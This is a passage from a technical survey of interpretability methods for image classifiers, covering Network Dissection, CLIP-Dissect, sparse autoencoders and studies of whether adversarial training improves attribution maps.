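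If $L_c(x)$ is the region marked with concept $c$, the match between unit and concept is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|},$$

where the bars count pixels. The sums include only images with at least one label from the concept's category. Otherwise a dog unit would lose points for responding to a dog in a photograph where nobody had marked any objects.

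A unit counts as a concept detector if its IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the unit is labeled with the one that has the highest IoU. A layer's score is its number of *unique detectors*, meaning the number of different concepts among its units' labels, so ten units labeled "dog" add only one.

Suppose a unit is active on 400 pixels, dogs cover 500 pixels, and the two regions share 100 pixels. The union has $400 + 500 - 100 = 800$ pixels, so the IoU is $100/800 = 0.125$. This is about three times the cut-off, although three quarters of the active region lies outside the dogs. With regions of the same sizes, an overlap of 35 pixels would be enough, since $35/865$ is just over 0.04. Calling such a unit a "detector" therefore overstates how closely it matches the concept. Some units match much better. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via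 Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, reports units for buses and aeroplanes with an IoU above 0.25.

Bau and his co-authors also asked crowdworkers whether the labels made sense. The raters saw 15 image patches that strongly activated a unit and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, 194 of the 256 units had a human-written description that raters accepted. For these units, a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the labels from Network Dissection. In the first layer the figures were 82% and 37%. In Zhou and colleagues' breakdown of the fifth layer by category, raters accepted the automatic label for 75% of object units, 67% of colour units and 39% of texture units, so counts of texture detectors are less reliable than counts of object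 detectors. There were only 12 colour units and 23 texture units.

### Individual units and mixtures of units

Single units may not be the right things to name. A layer with 256 units outputs 256 numbers at each position, which together give a point in a space with one axis per unit. A researcher could also measure how far the point lies along any other direction by taking a weighted mixture of the units. Earlier work claimed that random mixtures are as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If so, naming units would be no more informative than naming arbitrary directions.

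Bau and colleagues tested this claim by replacing the layer's output $f(x)$ with a randomly rotated version, $Qf(x)$. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. When they tried smaller rotations, the number declined steadily as the rotation approached $Q$.

A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from the rotated layer. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy on scenes and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original units and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times each on a scene network and an ImageNet network, and the number of detectors fell in both. It fell more in the scene network, which started with more detectors.

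The experiment shows that ordinary training puts nameable concepts on individual units far more often than chance would. It does not show that units are the best directions to name, because random directions are a weak baseline and a search for good directions might beat both. Judging a direction by eye can also mislead. From its top image patches, one mixture in the rotated layer seemed to detect heads consistently, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

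### How training changes the count

Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of different networks, because units that detect objects are most common there. Early layers mostly have units that detect colours and textures. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on objects from ImageNet, perhaps because a scene such as a kitchen or a street contains many objects that help to identify it.

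The training task made a large difference to which concepts the units detected. In supervised training people supply the labels, while in self-supervised training the answers come from the data, as when a network restores the colours of a greyscale photograph or reassembles an image cut into pieces. AlexNets trained on self-supervised tasks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The network trained to add colour had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input was greyscale. A network trained to predict the sound of a video developed some units for objects and parts. Bau and his co-authors think that units represent what the task requires. In the longer study, a network trained to write captions for photographs also developed many object detectors.

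Other comparisons kept the task fixed and changed the training procedure. Three AlexNets that started from different random weights developed similar numbers of concept detectors. Removing dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread, considerably reduced the number of detectors. Accuracy on scenes changed little, from about 50.0% for the ordinary networks to 49.2% without dropout and 50.5% with batch normalisation, so a change in training can remove many detectors without reducing accuracy.

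Bau's group suspects that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. If so, the concepts are still in the layer but no longer line up with single units. Counting detectors can't confirm this, because a detector will be missing whether the concept is spread over several units or the network never learned it. ResNets also use batch normalisation throughout, and they had the most unique detectors of all the architectures tested, so the effect in AlexNet may not occur in other networks.

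Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units increased the number of unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more.

Researchers disagree about how detectors develop. Bau and his co-authors saw object and part detectors appear after about 10,000 training steps and found no sign that units begin as texture detectors. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) tracked an 18-layer ResNet and found that after one pass through the training data its units mainly responded to lines and textures, with object and scene detectors appearing later. They got the same pattern with several labelling methods, including Network Dissection, so the labelling method probably does not explain the disagreement, though the architecture might.

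### Choices that change the count

The vocabulary limits which concepts the procedure can find. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room, a concept missing from Broden. The procedure might also miss a unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools, since its overlap with "chair" would be small. When two descriptions fit a unit, the vocabulary can affect which one the procedure assigns. Raters described one AlexNet unit as detecting windows, but its best match in Broden was the texture "chequered".

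The activation threshold also affects which colours can have detectors. A unit is active on about 0.5% of all pixels. If a colour covers a share $p$ of the pixels, the best possible unit has its whole active region inside that colour, and its IoU is about $0.005/p$. This exceeds 0.04 only if $p$ is below 0.125, so a colour that covers more than an eighth of the dataset's pixels cannot have a detector. If the unit were active on 4% of pixels instead, the bound would be $0.04/p$, and no colour would be too common to have a detector.

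Zhou and his co-authors observed the corresponding shift when they varied the threshold. With larger active regions, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. Two units that looked like detectors of paintings and horses at 0.5% both became detectors of "brown". With active regions smaller than 0.5%, fewer units matched objects. They chose 0.5% because it brings out specific concepts. This is sensible, but the balance between colours and objects therefore depends partly on the settings. The IoU cut-off seems to matter less, since moving it changed the number of detectors in every network but not the networks' ranking.

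Counting unique concepts gives "red" and "horse" equal weight, but Broden has far fewer colours than objects. It has 11 colours and 47 textures, so a layer with 200 units that detect colours and textures can score at most 58 for them, while the same 200 units could match 200 different objects. A training method that shifts units from objects to colours, as adversarial training appears to do, can therefore lower the count even if every unit still matches a concept. Counting all detectors would avoid this limit, but duplicates would raise the score. Reporting each category separately, as both accounts of Network Dissection do, is safest and lets readers decide how much weight to give a colour unit.

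Layer size affects the ranking of architectures. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. When Zhou and his co-authors divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units in the layer, VGG came first. They prefer the raw count because it measures how many different concepts a network covers, but they acknowledge that it may favour large networks.

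### Labels from an open vocabulary

Marking regions in images is slow, and every new concept needs new marks. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this labeling by using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns each image or piece of text into a list of numbers, and an image and a description that fits it get similar lists. CLIP can therefore estimate how well any word fits any image.

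The method needs a set of images without labels and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP first scores every word against every image. The program then runs the network under study and records each unit's average activation on each image. Finally it looks for the word whose scores best match the unit's activations. Simple cosine similarity works badly here, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. Their preferred measure is a graded version of

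$$\log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t),$$

where $B_k$ is the set of images that most activate unit $k$, $p(t \mid B_k)$ is the probability, according to CLIP, that word $t$ fits all of them, and $p(t)$ is the average of that probability over the units in the layer. The second term counts against words that would suit almost any unit.

Labelling methods can be tested on output units, because each output unit represents a known class. In a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, 267 output units have a class name that is also in Broden's vocabulary. Choosing from that vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right label to 58% of these units and Network Dissection to 44%. When Oikarinen and Weng used the ImageNet class names as the word list, CLIP-Dissect correctly labelled 95% of the output units of an ImageNet network. It also named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units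 using a set of images without any dogs, which Network Dissection cannot do. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in about four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

CLIP-Dissect averages each activation map into one number, so it loses information about which part of the picture activated the unit. It gave the label "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes, and "underwater" to one that responds to something like blue. It completely missed a unit for white backgrounds. These errors tend to name objects and scenes instead of colours and textures, so they could bias a comparison between a network with many colour units and one with many object units.

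Researchers must still choose a cut-off for calling a unit interpretable. Oikarinen and Weng had two people judge labels for 500 units on the ten images that activated each unit most, and the average score was 0.655 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then set the cut-off so that the units above it averaged at least 0.75. By this standard, 70% of the units in a scene network and 78% of those in an ImageNet network were interpretable. These percentages can't be compared with counts from Network Dissection, where a unit counts as a detector only if its IoU is above 0.04. Khan and colleagues treat both methods as instances of one scheme, in which the labeller supplies the match score and determines the cut-off.

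Other methods extend the vocabulary of concepts in different ways. MILAN trains a model to write captions for the images that activate a unit most, which *CoSy* (2024) describes as a step beyond predefined labels. INVERT combines concepts and doesn't require images with marked regions.

### Checking the labels

As more labelling methods appeared, researchers also developed more ways to evaluate them. *CoSy* notes that the tests of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT against known meanings covered only output units, which people already understand without these methods. To judge labels for hidden units, researchers usually looked at the images that activated each unit most.

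Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show what can go wrong. Imagine a unit that responds to pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three. One can score a label by the share of active images that show the concept, by the share of the concept's images that activate the unit, or by IoU:

| Label | Share of active images with the concept | Share of concept images that activate the unit | IoU |
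|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Consider a unit that is active on all images of pets and no others. Every active image shows an animal, so looking only at active images can't distinguish "pet" from "animal" as the unit's label. The unit is also active on every image of a dog, so looking only at a concept's images can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Of the three measures, only intersection over union (IoU) identifies "pet", because both active images without the concept and inactive images with it lower the score.

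They turned this into two tests for 18 measures. One test deletes half of a correct concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The other adds wrong labels until the concept is twice as common, which makes it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. IoU fell for 94% of units in the first test and nearly 100% in the second. The share of a unit's activating images that contain the concept fell for 99% of units in the first test and for none in the second. Five measures passed overall, including IoU and plain correlation.

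This supports Network Dissection's formula but weakens the evidence that its labels satisfy people. The crowdworkers in 2017 and the raters of CLIP-Dissect saw only strongly activating patches, so they could not have noticed that a label was too broad. CLIP-Dissect's own score builds on a measure that passed the tests only with some settings.

Passing is also only a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known concepts to test how well each measure ranked correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation scored 0.88 out of 1 and IoU scored 0.81. They think IoU loses information because it reduces each activation to "active" or "inactive", and no single threshold suits all units.

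*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examined units in AlexNet and units that others had called object detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Even the most selective units either missed many images of their object or responded to many images without it. The paper concludes that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. The dispute is partly over what "object detector" means, because a unit with an IoU of 0.04 or 0.125 can still have many misses and false alarms. Similarly, in CLIP-Dissect's examples, the labels fit the top 0.1% of images well, but images sampled from the top 1% or 5% were often only loosely related to the label, especially for objects.

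*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a sampling scheme that cut the estimated cost of a large crowdsourced study of unit labels from $108,000 to $720. The scheme also allowed raters to judge more than the images that activate a unit most strongly. Of five leading methods for labelling vision units, Linear Explanations did best by a clear margin.

### Units that respond to several things

Some misses and false alarms occur because a unit responds to several things but its label names only one. Bau and colleagues show one GoogLeNet unit that responds to horses and dogs, which a broader label might cover, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. Researchers call units that respond to unrelated things *polysemantic*.

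Network Dissection barely penalises them. Suppose a unit splits its active region equally among $m$ unrelated concepts, each of which covers as many pixels as the whole active region. The overlap with any one concept is $1/m$ of the region, and the IoU is

$$\frac{1/m}{2-1/m} = \frac{1}{2m-1}.$$

This is 0.33 with two concepts and 0.043 with twelve, which still passes. The results would list the unit as a detector of only one of the twelve concepts.

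A leading explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units. For example, in a layer with two units, a dog might produce the activations $(1, 0)$, a car $(0, 1)$ and a boat $(0.7, 0.7)$. Each unit responds to two of the three concepts, so neither can be labeled with just one. The network can still tell the concepts apart by direction as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together, because an image with both would give $(1, 1)$, which points the same way as a boat.

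### How sparse autoencoders work

If concepts correspond to directions, it makes sense to search for the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large set. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, write it as

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\top}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top} z + b.$$

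Here $x$ is the list of activations that the network produces for an image, not the image itself. The encoder turns it into a usually longer list $z$, whose entries are called latents. In the basic version, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. The decoder gives each latent a direction and adds up the directions, weighted by the latents, to get the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

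where the first term demands an accurate reconstruction and the second, the sum of the absolute values of the latents, pushes most of them to zero. Another common version drops the penalty and simply keeps the $K$ largest latents.

In the two-unit example, an autoencoder with three latents can learn one direction each for dog, car and boat. It could also represent a boat as 0.7 of a dog plus 0.7 of a car, but the penalty would be 1.4 instead of 1, so training favours the separate boat latent. The same penalty causes a mistake when a dog and a car appear together, because the penalty for representing $(1,1)$ as a large boat is about 1.43, compared with 2 for correctly representing it as a dog plus a car.

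Sparse autoencoders first became popular for language models, and researchers now train them on vision models too. The number of latents can exceed 100,000 (*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, 2026), so labelling them by hand is impractical. Researchers commonly give a model the images that activate each latent most strongly and have it write a description. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this may fail for latents that do not respond to one particular place in the image. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes artificially activating a latent inside the vision model and having the attached language model describe the result.

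### Scoring directions instead of units

A count of concepts means something different for an autoencoder's latents than for units, because a rotation that removes 80% of the unique detectors among units, as in the rotation experiment, need not remove any among latents. Rotating the layer changes $x$ to $Qx$. If the encoder's and decoder's directions and the bias $b$ are rotated in the same way, the latents $z$ do not change. The reconstruction becomes $Q\hat x$, and its error has the same length because rotations preserve lengths. So the best autoencoder for the rotated layer is as good as the best one for the original and has the same latents.

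The unit count measures whether concepts line up with the network's own axes, while the latent count measures whether a sparse set of directions, which need not be those axes, can separate them. If a training method lowers only the unit count, the concepts have probably moved off the axes without disappearing. This possibility applies to batch normalisation and to the missing object units in robust models. However, the latent count depends on the autoencoder as well as the network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), training an autoencoder is sensitive to its random starting weights and to the strength of the sparsity penalty. Network Dissection had no second model to train, and its counts were stable across different starting weights of the network.

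The latents don't always match human concepts either. One concept may split into several latents, such as one for stripes and another for bellies instead of one for "striped belly". A general latent may have gaps that more specific ones fill, and concepts that often occur together may merge into one latent. Klotz and colleagues therefore returned to human annotations, as in Network Dissection. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of two large vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and compared each latent with labels for birds' features or for objects in everyday scenes. A latent counts as active in an image if its value is above zero. The match score is $F_1$, which is twice the overlap between the images where the latent is active and the images with the label, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It ranks matches in the same order as IoU. Combinations of up to three latents consistently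 matched concepts better than the best single latent.

Their comparison with random models shows that an *untrained* autoencoder gets a higher match score the more latents it has, because more latents produce more chance matches. This problem probably also affects counts of units. They subtract the untrained autoencoder's score as a baseline before comparing autoencoders of different sizes. The widely used monosemanticity score, which measures how alike a latent's top images are, hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones or from random numbers when averaged over all latents. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses this score as its main measure of interpretability. The score does not involve named concepts, so a latent can score well without matching anything a person would call a concept.

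Klotz and colleagues then tested the matches with edited photographs. They used an image-editing model to change one thing in each picture, for instance a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and measured whether the latents matched to "spotted" switched on and those matched to "plain" switched off. The latents of trained autoencoders tended to do so, while untrained autoencoders scored close to zero. But a better match did not guarantee a better response to the edits. With one common type of autoencoder trained on the bird pictures, the match score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the two scores also diverged at large sizes for several types. Klotz and colleagues recommend using moderate sizes and reporting both scores. Anyone comparing two networks through autoencoders would also have to use the same type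 and size of autoencoder for both, because changing either can change the score even when the network stays the same.

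## Training methods compared by their attribution maps

It is hard to decide which of two networks has better attribution maps. The first comparisons of training methods left readers to judge the maps by eye. Later researchers scored the maps instead, but different scores lead to different conclusions about whether adversarial training improves them at all.

### Comparisons by eye

Tsipras and colleagues trained standard and robust versions of a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on a reduced ImageNet, which merges many of the original classes into broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack used in training could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST, 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on the reduced ImageNet. They also trained robust networks against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. For the photographs,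 they clipped extreme gradient values and rescaled the rest but did no other processing, so the contrast between clear and noisy gradients came from the networks.

They then started from a test image and repeatedly changed its pixels along the gradient to raise the loss, allowing much larger changes than in training. On the reduced ImageNet, the Euclidean size of the change was limited to 40, compared with 1 in training. The result looked like a noisy copy of the original with a standard network, but often looked like a picture of another class with a robust one. This is a stronger test than a saliency map, which only describes tiny changes to one image, because the gradients at many successive images had to add up to something recognisable.

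Later researchers call this property *perceptually aligned gradients* and usually test for it by changing an image to look more like a chosen class to the model, then looking at the result. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) wrote in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that the property had no numerical measure. They also pointed out that countless different changes would make an image look more like a given class, so there is no single correct gradient to compare with.

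Two other visual comparisons gave similar results. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) used SmoothGrad, which averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of an image. The maps of robust networks often showed the outline of the main object. Zhang and Zhu concluded that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture, and supported this by measuring accuracy on images with damaged shapes or textures. Margeloiu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to diagnose skin lesions and found sharper saliency maps after adversarial training. The maps highlighted areas of varied colour inside the lesion, a common sign of melanoma. This agreement with medical knowledge is more reassuring than a clear outline, but it is still a judgment of how the map looks.

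*Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes an early attempt to measure alignment numerically instead of judging it by eye. A classifier receives the gradient maps instead of the photographs, and its accuracy is the measure of alignment. On CIFAR-10, maps from the paper's own training method scored better than those from a baseline. However, the loss gradient depends on the correct label as well as the image, so a map could reveal the class to a classifier without resembling the image.

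### Nine kinds of map on twelve networks

The visual comparisons each used one kind of map, usually a plain or averaged gradient. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, tested whether the advantage of robust networks extends to other kinds of map. They used standard and robust versions of five architectures (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2), all trained on ImageNet, and two ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, a method that uses both ordinary and attacked images.

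Their nine attribution methods fall into three groups:

- **Gradient-based:** the plain gradient; Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients at points between a blank image and the picture; and SHAP, which estimates how much each pixel contributes when other pixels are present or absent.
- **CAM-based:** Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM, which takes the weight of each activation map directly from the network's last layer and therefore works only for some architectures.
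- **Masking:** Fong and Vedaldi's method, a later version of it called Extremal Perturbation, RISE, and LIME, which blanks out random patches of the image.

Masking methods have settings that researchers usually choose for standard networks. Nourelahi and colleagues tuned these settings separately for each network, on 250 images that they did not use in the main comparison. This made the comparison fairer, because Fong and Vedaldi's method worked best with 400 to 500 optimisation steps on the standard networks but with only 10 on every robust one.

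They scored each map in four ways, using ImageNet images with a hand-drawn box around the object. The *Pointing Game* counts a map as correct if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. *Weakly supervised localisation* (localisation) draws a box around the high-scoring part of the map and counts the map as correct if the IoU of the two boxes exceeds 0.5. *Deletion* blanks out pixels in order of importance, 448 at a time, and measures the area under the curve of the class probability. A low score is good, because removing the important pixels should make the probability fall quickly. *Insertion* starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, so a high score is good.

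Large, central objects make localisation too easy. On ImageNet, a plain blob in the middle of the picture is correct about 52% of the time. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore removed images whose box covered more than half the area, along with images that had several boxes. Their main results use, for each pair of networks, 2,000 images that both the standard and the robust version classified correctly. The table shows which version did better:

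| Kind of map | Pointing Game and localisation | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Robust | Standard | Robust |
| CAM-based | No significant difference | Standard | Robust |
| Masking | No significant difference | Standard | Robust |

The improvement that Tsipras and colleagues saw in gradients also appears when a program checks the location of the important pixels, but only for gradient maps. On 2,000 random images, including ones that the networks got wrong, the standard networks did better with masking maps.

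The CAM-based heat maps of standard and robust networks looked alike for most images, probably because these maps are too coarse to show pixel-level noise. That noise makes the saliency maps of standard networks hard to read, and adversarial training removes it.

The size of the effect also depends on the architecture. These are the average results of Nourelahi and colleagues over the eight methods that work on every network:

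| Architecture | Localisation, standard / robust (%) | Insertion, standard / robust | Deletion, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.8 / 41.8 | 0.582 / 0.333 | 0.074 / 0.030 |
| GoogLeNet | 50.9 / 52.6 | 0.632 / 0.428 | 0.073 / 0.051 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 50.3 / 50.7 | 0.611 / 0.338 | 0.086 / 0.034 |
| ResNet-50 | 46.1 / 53.3 | 0.727 / 0.496 | 0.108 / 0.057 |
| DenseNet-161 | 45.7 / 52.1 | 0.780 / 0.579 | 0.135 / 0.054 |

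Robust training improved average localisation by about 7 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 6 for DenseNet-161. It made little difference for GoogLeNet and MobileNet, and AlexNet got slightly worse. Comparing only ResNet-50s, as many researchers do, would have overestimated the benefit.

Localisation depended more on the attribution method than on the training. Averaged over the ten standard and robust networks, it ranged from 31.6% for Fong and Vedaldi's method to 62.3% for Grad-CAM, with the plain gradient at 47.0%. Someone who only wants a heat map that covers the object will usually gain more by switching from the gradient to Grad-CAM than by retraining the network. Switching also has a much smaller drawback. Grad-CAM took 34 milliseconds per image and the gradient 26, while robust training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 56.3%.

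AdvProp avoids that loss of accuracy. The better of the two AdvProp networks, trained with a one-step attack, had an accuracy of 77.3%. Its localisation score was 50.1%, a gain more than half as large as that from full adversarial training. The other network, trained with a five-step attack, scored 48.1% and did worse in the Pointing Game than the standard ResNet-50 (78.5% versus 80.1%). So a stronger attack in training doesn't reliably produce maps that localise better.

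Nourelahi and colleagues acknowledge that the two location scores rest on the assumption that the network recognises the object from the object itself. If a network recognises boats partly by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water, which would lower both scores. A robust network might score higher because its maps are more accurate, because it relies more on the object, or because its gradients trace whatever stands out in a photograph.

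### Why Insertion and Deletion give opposite results

Insertion and Deletion are both meant to measure whether the pixels that a map ranks highly matter to the network, but for all three groups of maps, Insertion favoured the standard networks and Deletion favoured the robust ones. Nourelahi and colleagues traced this disagreement to the networks' confidence. On images that both versions classified correctly, the standard ResNet-50 gave the correct class an average probability of 0.89, and the robust one gave it 0.56. Across the architectures, the standard networks were about 1.8 times as confident as the robust ones.

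Deletion and Insertion can favor one network over another for reasons unrelated to the quality of their maps. Suppose a standard network and a robust one have the same map for a picture, and blanking out pixels reduces the class probability by the same proportion in both. On the full picture, the probability is 0.9 for the standard network and 0.5 for the robust one. If the average probability during Deletion is a tenth of the full-picture value, the scores are 0.09 and 0.05, and the robust network scores better. If the average during Insertion is 80% of the full-picture value, the scores are 0.72 and 0.40, and the standard network scores better.

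The measurements fit this explanation. The rank correlation between average confidence and average Deletion score was 0.88 across networks, and across individual images it was 0.78. Insertion and Deletion scores had a correlation of 0.86. Since a high score is good for Insertion and bad for Deletion, a map that did well on one usually did badly on the other. For one photograph of a pay phone, the standard and robust GoogLeNets had nearly identical CAM heat maps, but the robust network's map scored better on Deletion and the standard network's scored better on Insertion. Both scores correlated only weakly with the two measures of location, the Pointing Game and localisation (between −0.10 and 0.18).

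Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using Insertion or Deletion to compare models whose confidence differs. Dividing each network's average score by its average confidence gives a rough idea of how much confidence matters. For ResNet-50, Insertion then comes to 0.82 for the standard network and 0.89 for the robust one, which reverses the ranking, and the same happens in the other four architectures. After the same division, the robust network still scores better on Deletion in every architecture except GoogLeNet. The correction is crude, because probabilities need not shrink in proportion when pixels disappear, but it suggests that the standard networks' lead on Insertion comes from their confidence rather than from their maps.

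Another weakness of blanking out pixels is that it creates pictures unlike any in the training data, and networks are often unreliable on such pictures. A black pixel can also carry meaning. Nourelahi and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a lit match, where it can represent the darkness around the flame.

Whether adversarial training gives "better attribution maps" therefore depends on the type of map and the score used to judge it. The best-supported claim is that gradient-based maps of robust networks put more of their weight on the object. Nourelahi and colleagues add that the most objective test would be whether a map improves people's performance at a task, but that this was impractical for so many combinations.

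### Other training methods with image-like gradients

Ross and Doshi-Velez got readable gradients without adversarial training by training networks with a gradient penalty, a method Etmann and colleagues later used. According to Tsipras and colleagues, when attacks on these networks targeted a particular class, they turned digits and other characters into images that resembled that class. The networks also resisted several attacks available at the time.

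Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, studied randomised smoothing. This method turns an ordinary network $f$, called the base network, into a new classifier by averaging its outputs over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

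Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise added to the pixels and $\sigma$ sets its strength. Averaging makes it hard for a small alteration to change the result. It also allows a proof, for a given image, that no alteration below a certain Euclidean length can change the label. There was no known way to obtain such a proof for large adversarially trained networks.

Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet images, using $\sigma=0.5$, and repeated the experiment of pushing photographs towards a chosen class. The altered photographs resembled the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network, while a standard network gave only grainy versions of the originals. The procedure tended to produce a single, coherent object with $\sigma=1$, but scattered features of the class across the picture with $\sigma=0.25$. Stronger smoothing makes the classifier more robust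 but less accurate, so here too the clearest images came from less accurate classifiers. When they generated pictures from random starting images, the results looked like the right class but often lacked overall coherence, as in a picture of a solar dish that contained several overlapping dishes.

Kaur and colleagues take this as support for the idea that perceptually aligned gradients are a general property of robust classifiers. Smoothing is a special case, though, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

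$$\nabla \hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the SmoothGrad map of the base network, so the saliency map of a smoothed classifier is itself a SmoothGrad map. Researchers developed SmoothGrad to make noisy maps clearer. The base network was also trained on noisy images, so comparing the smoothed classifier with a standard network does not show how much of the improvement comes from the training and how much from the averaging.

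Even networks trained against only very small alterations can have perceptually aligned gradients, according to work by Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) that Ganz and colleagues cite. All these methods reduce a network's sensitivity to small pixel changes, which fits the theory of Srinivas and colleagues that robust training mainly removes sensitivity to changes that lead away from natural images.

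### Training for image-like gradients

If robust training makes gradients look like images, training a network to have image-like gradients might make it robust. The difficulty is to find gradients for the network to imitate. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, took them from an adversarially trained network. For each training image they computed that network's SmoothGrad map for the correct class and set its weaker values to zero. They then trained a new network, without attacked images, to minimise

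$$L - \lambda_d \cos\big(\nabla f_y(x),\, I(x)\big) + \lambda_m \lVert \nabla f_y(x)\rVert,$$

where $L$ is the usual loss, $f_y$ the score of the correct class and $I(x)$ the target map. The middle term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the target, and the last one penalises large gradients.

A small gradient alone can make a network more robust, so the experiment needed controls. Noack and colleagues trained some networks with scrambled targets, which have the same pixel values in random positions. For others they took the targets from a standard network. They also tested a penalty on the size of the gradients of all class scores, with no target map. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10, where the attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255 or 8/255:

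| Training | Ordinary images (%) | Attack of 4/255 (%) | Attack of 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 85.4 | 32.3 | 2.5 |
| Scrambled target maps | 85.7 | 29.2 | 1.9 |
| SmoothGrad maps from a standard network | 84.4 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
| Plain gradients from a robust network | 85.4 | 39.9 | 8.2 |
| SmoothGrad maps from a robust network | 85.7 | 46.6 | 14.3 |
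| Adversarial training | 90.3 | 59.4 | 25.4 |

Against the weaker attack, scrambled targets account for most of the improvement over standard training, from 0.7% to 29.2%. This gain presumably comes from the smaller gradients, since it can't come from the content of the maps. Intact maps from the robust network add another 17 points. On MNIST, Noack and colleagues scrambled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in each target. Robustness declined as they scrambled more, even though the gradients became smaller. The pattern in the target therefore affects robustness separately from gradient size.

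It is much less clear whether the pattern matters because people find it interpretable. Maps from the standard network helped no more than scrambled ones, and the useful maps all came from a network that was already robust, so the new network may have copied some of that network's behaviour. Noack and colleagues reply that clearer maps gave more robustness, since SmoothGrad maps worked better than the robust network's plain gradients. But a SmoothGrad map combines gradients from many points around the image, so it may also contain more information about the robust network than a single gradient. Noack and colleagues do not offer the method as a practical defence, because it requires an adversarially trained network to begin with.

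Ganz and colleagues removed the robust network from the procedure. Their loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\sum_{y=1}^{C}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla f_y(x),\, g(x,y)\big)\Big),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $C$ the number of classes and $g(x,y)$ a target gradient for image $x$ and class $y$. It has no penalty on the size of the gradient. The simplest targets are $g(x,y)=r_y-x$, which point from the image towards a representative $r_y$ of the class. The representative can be one training image, the average of all training images in the class, or the nearest image of that class. More refined targets come from a diffusion model.

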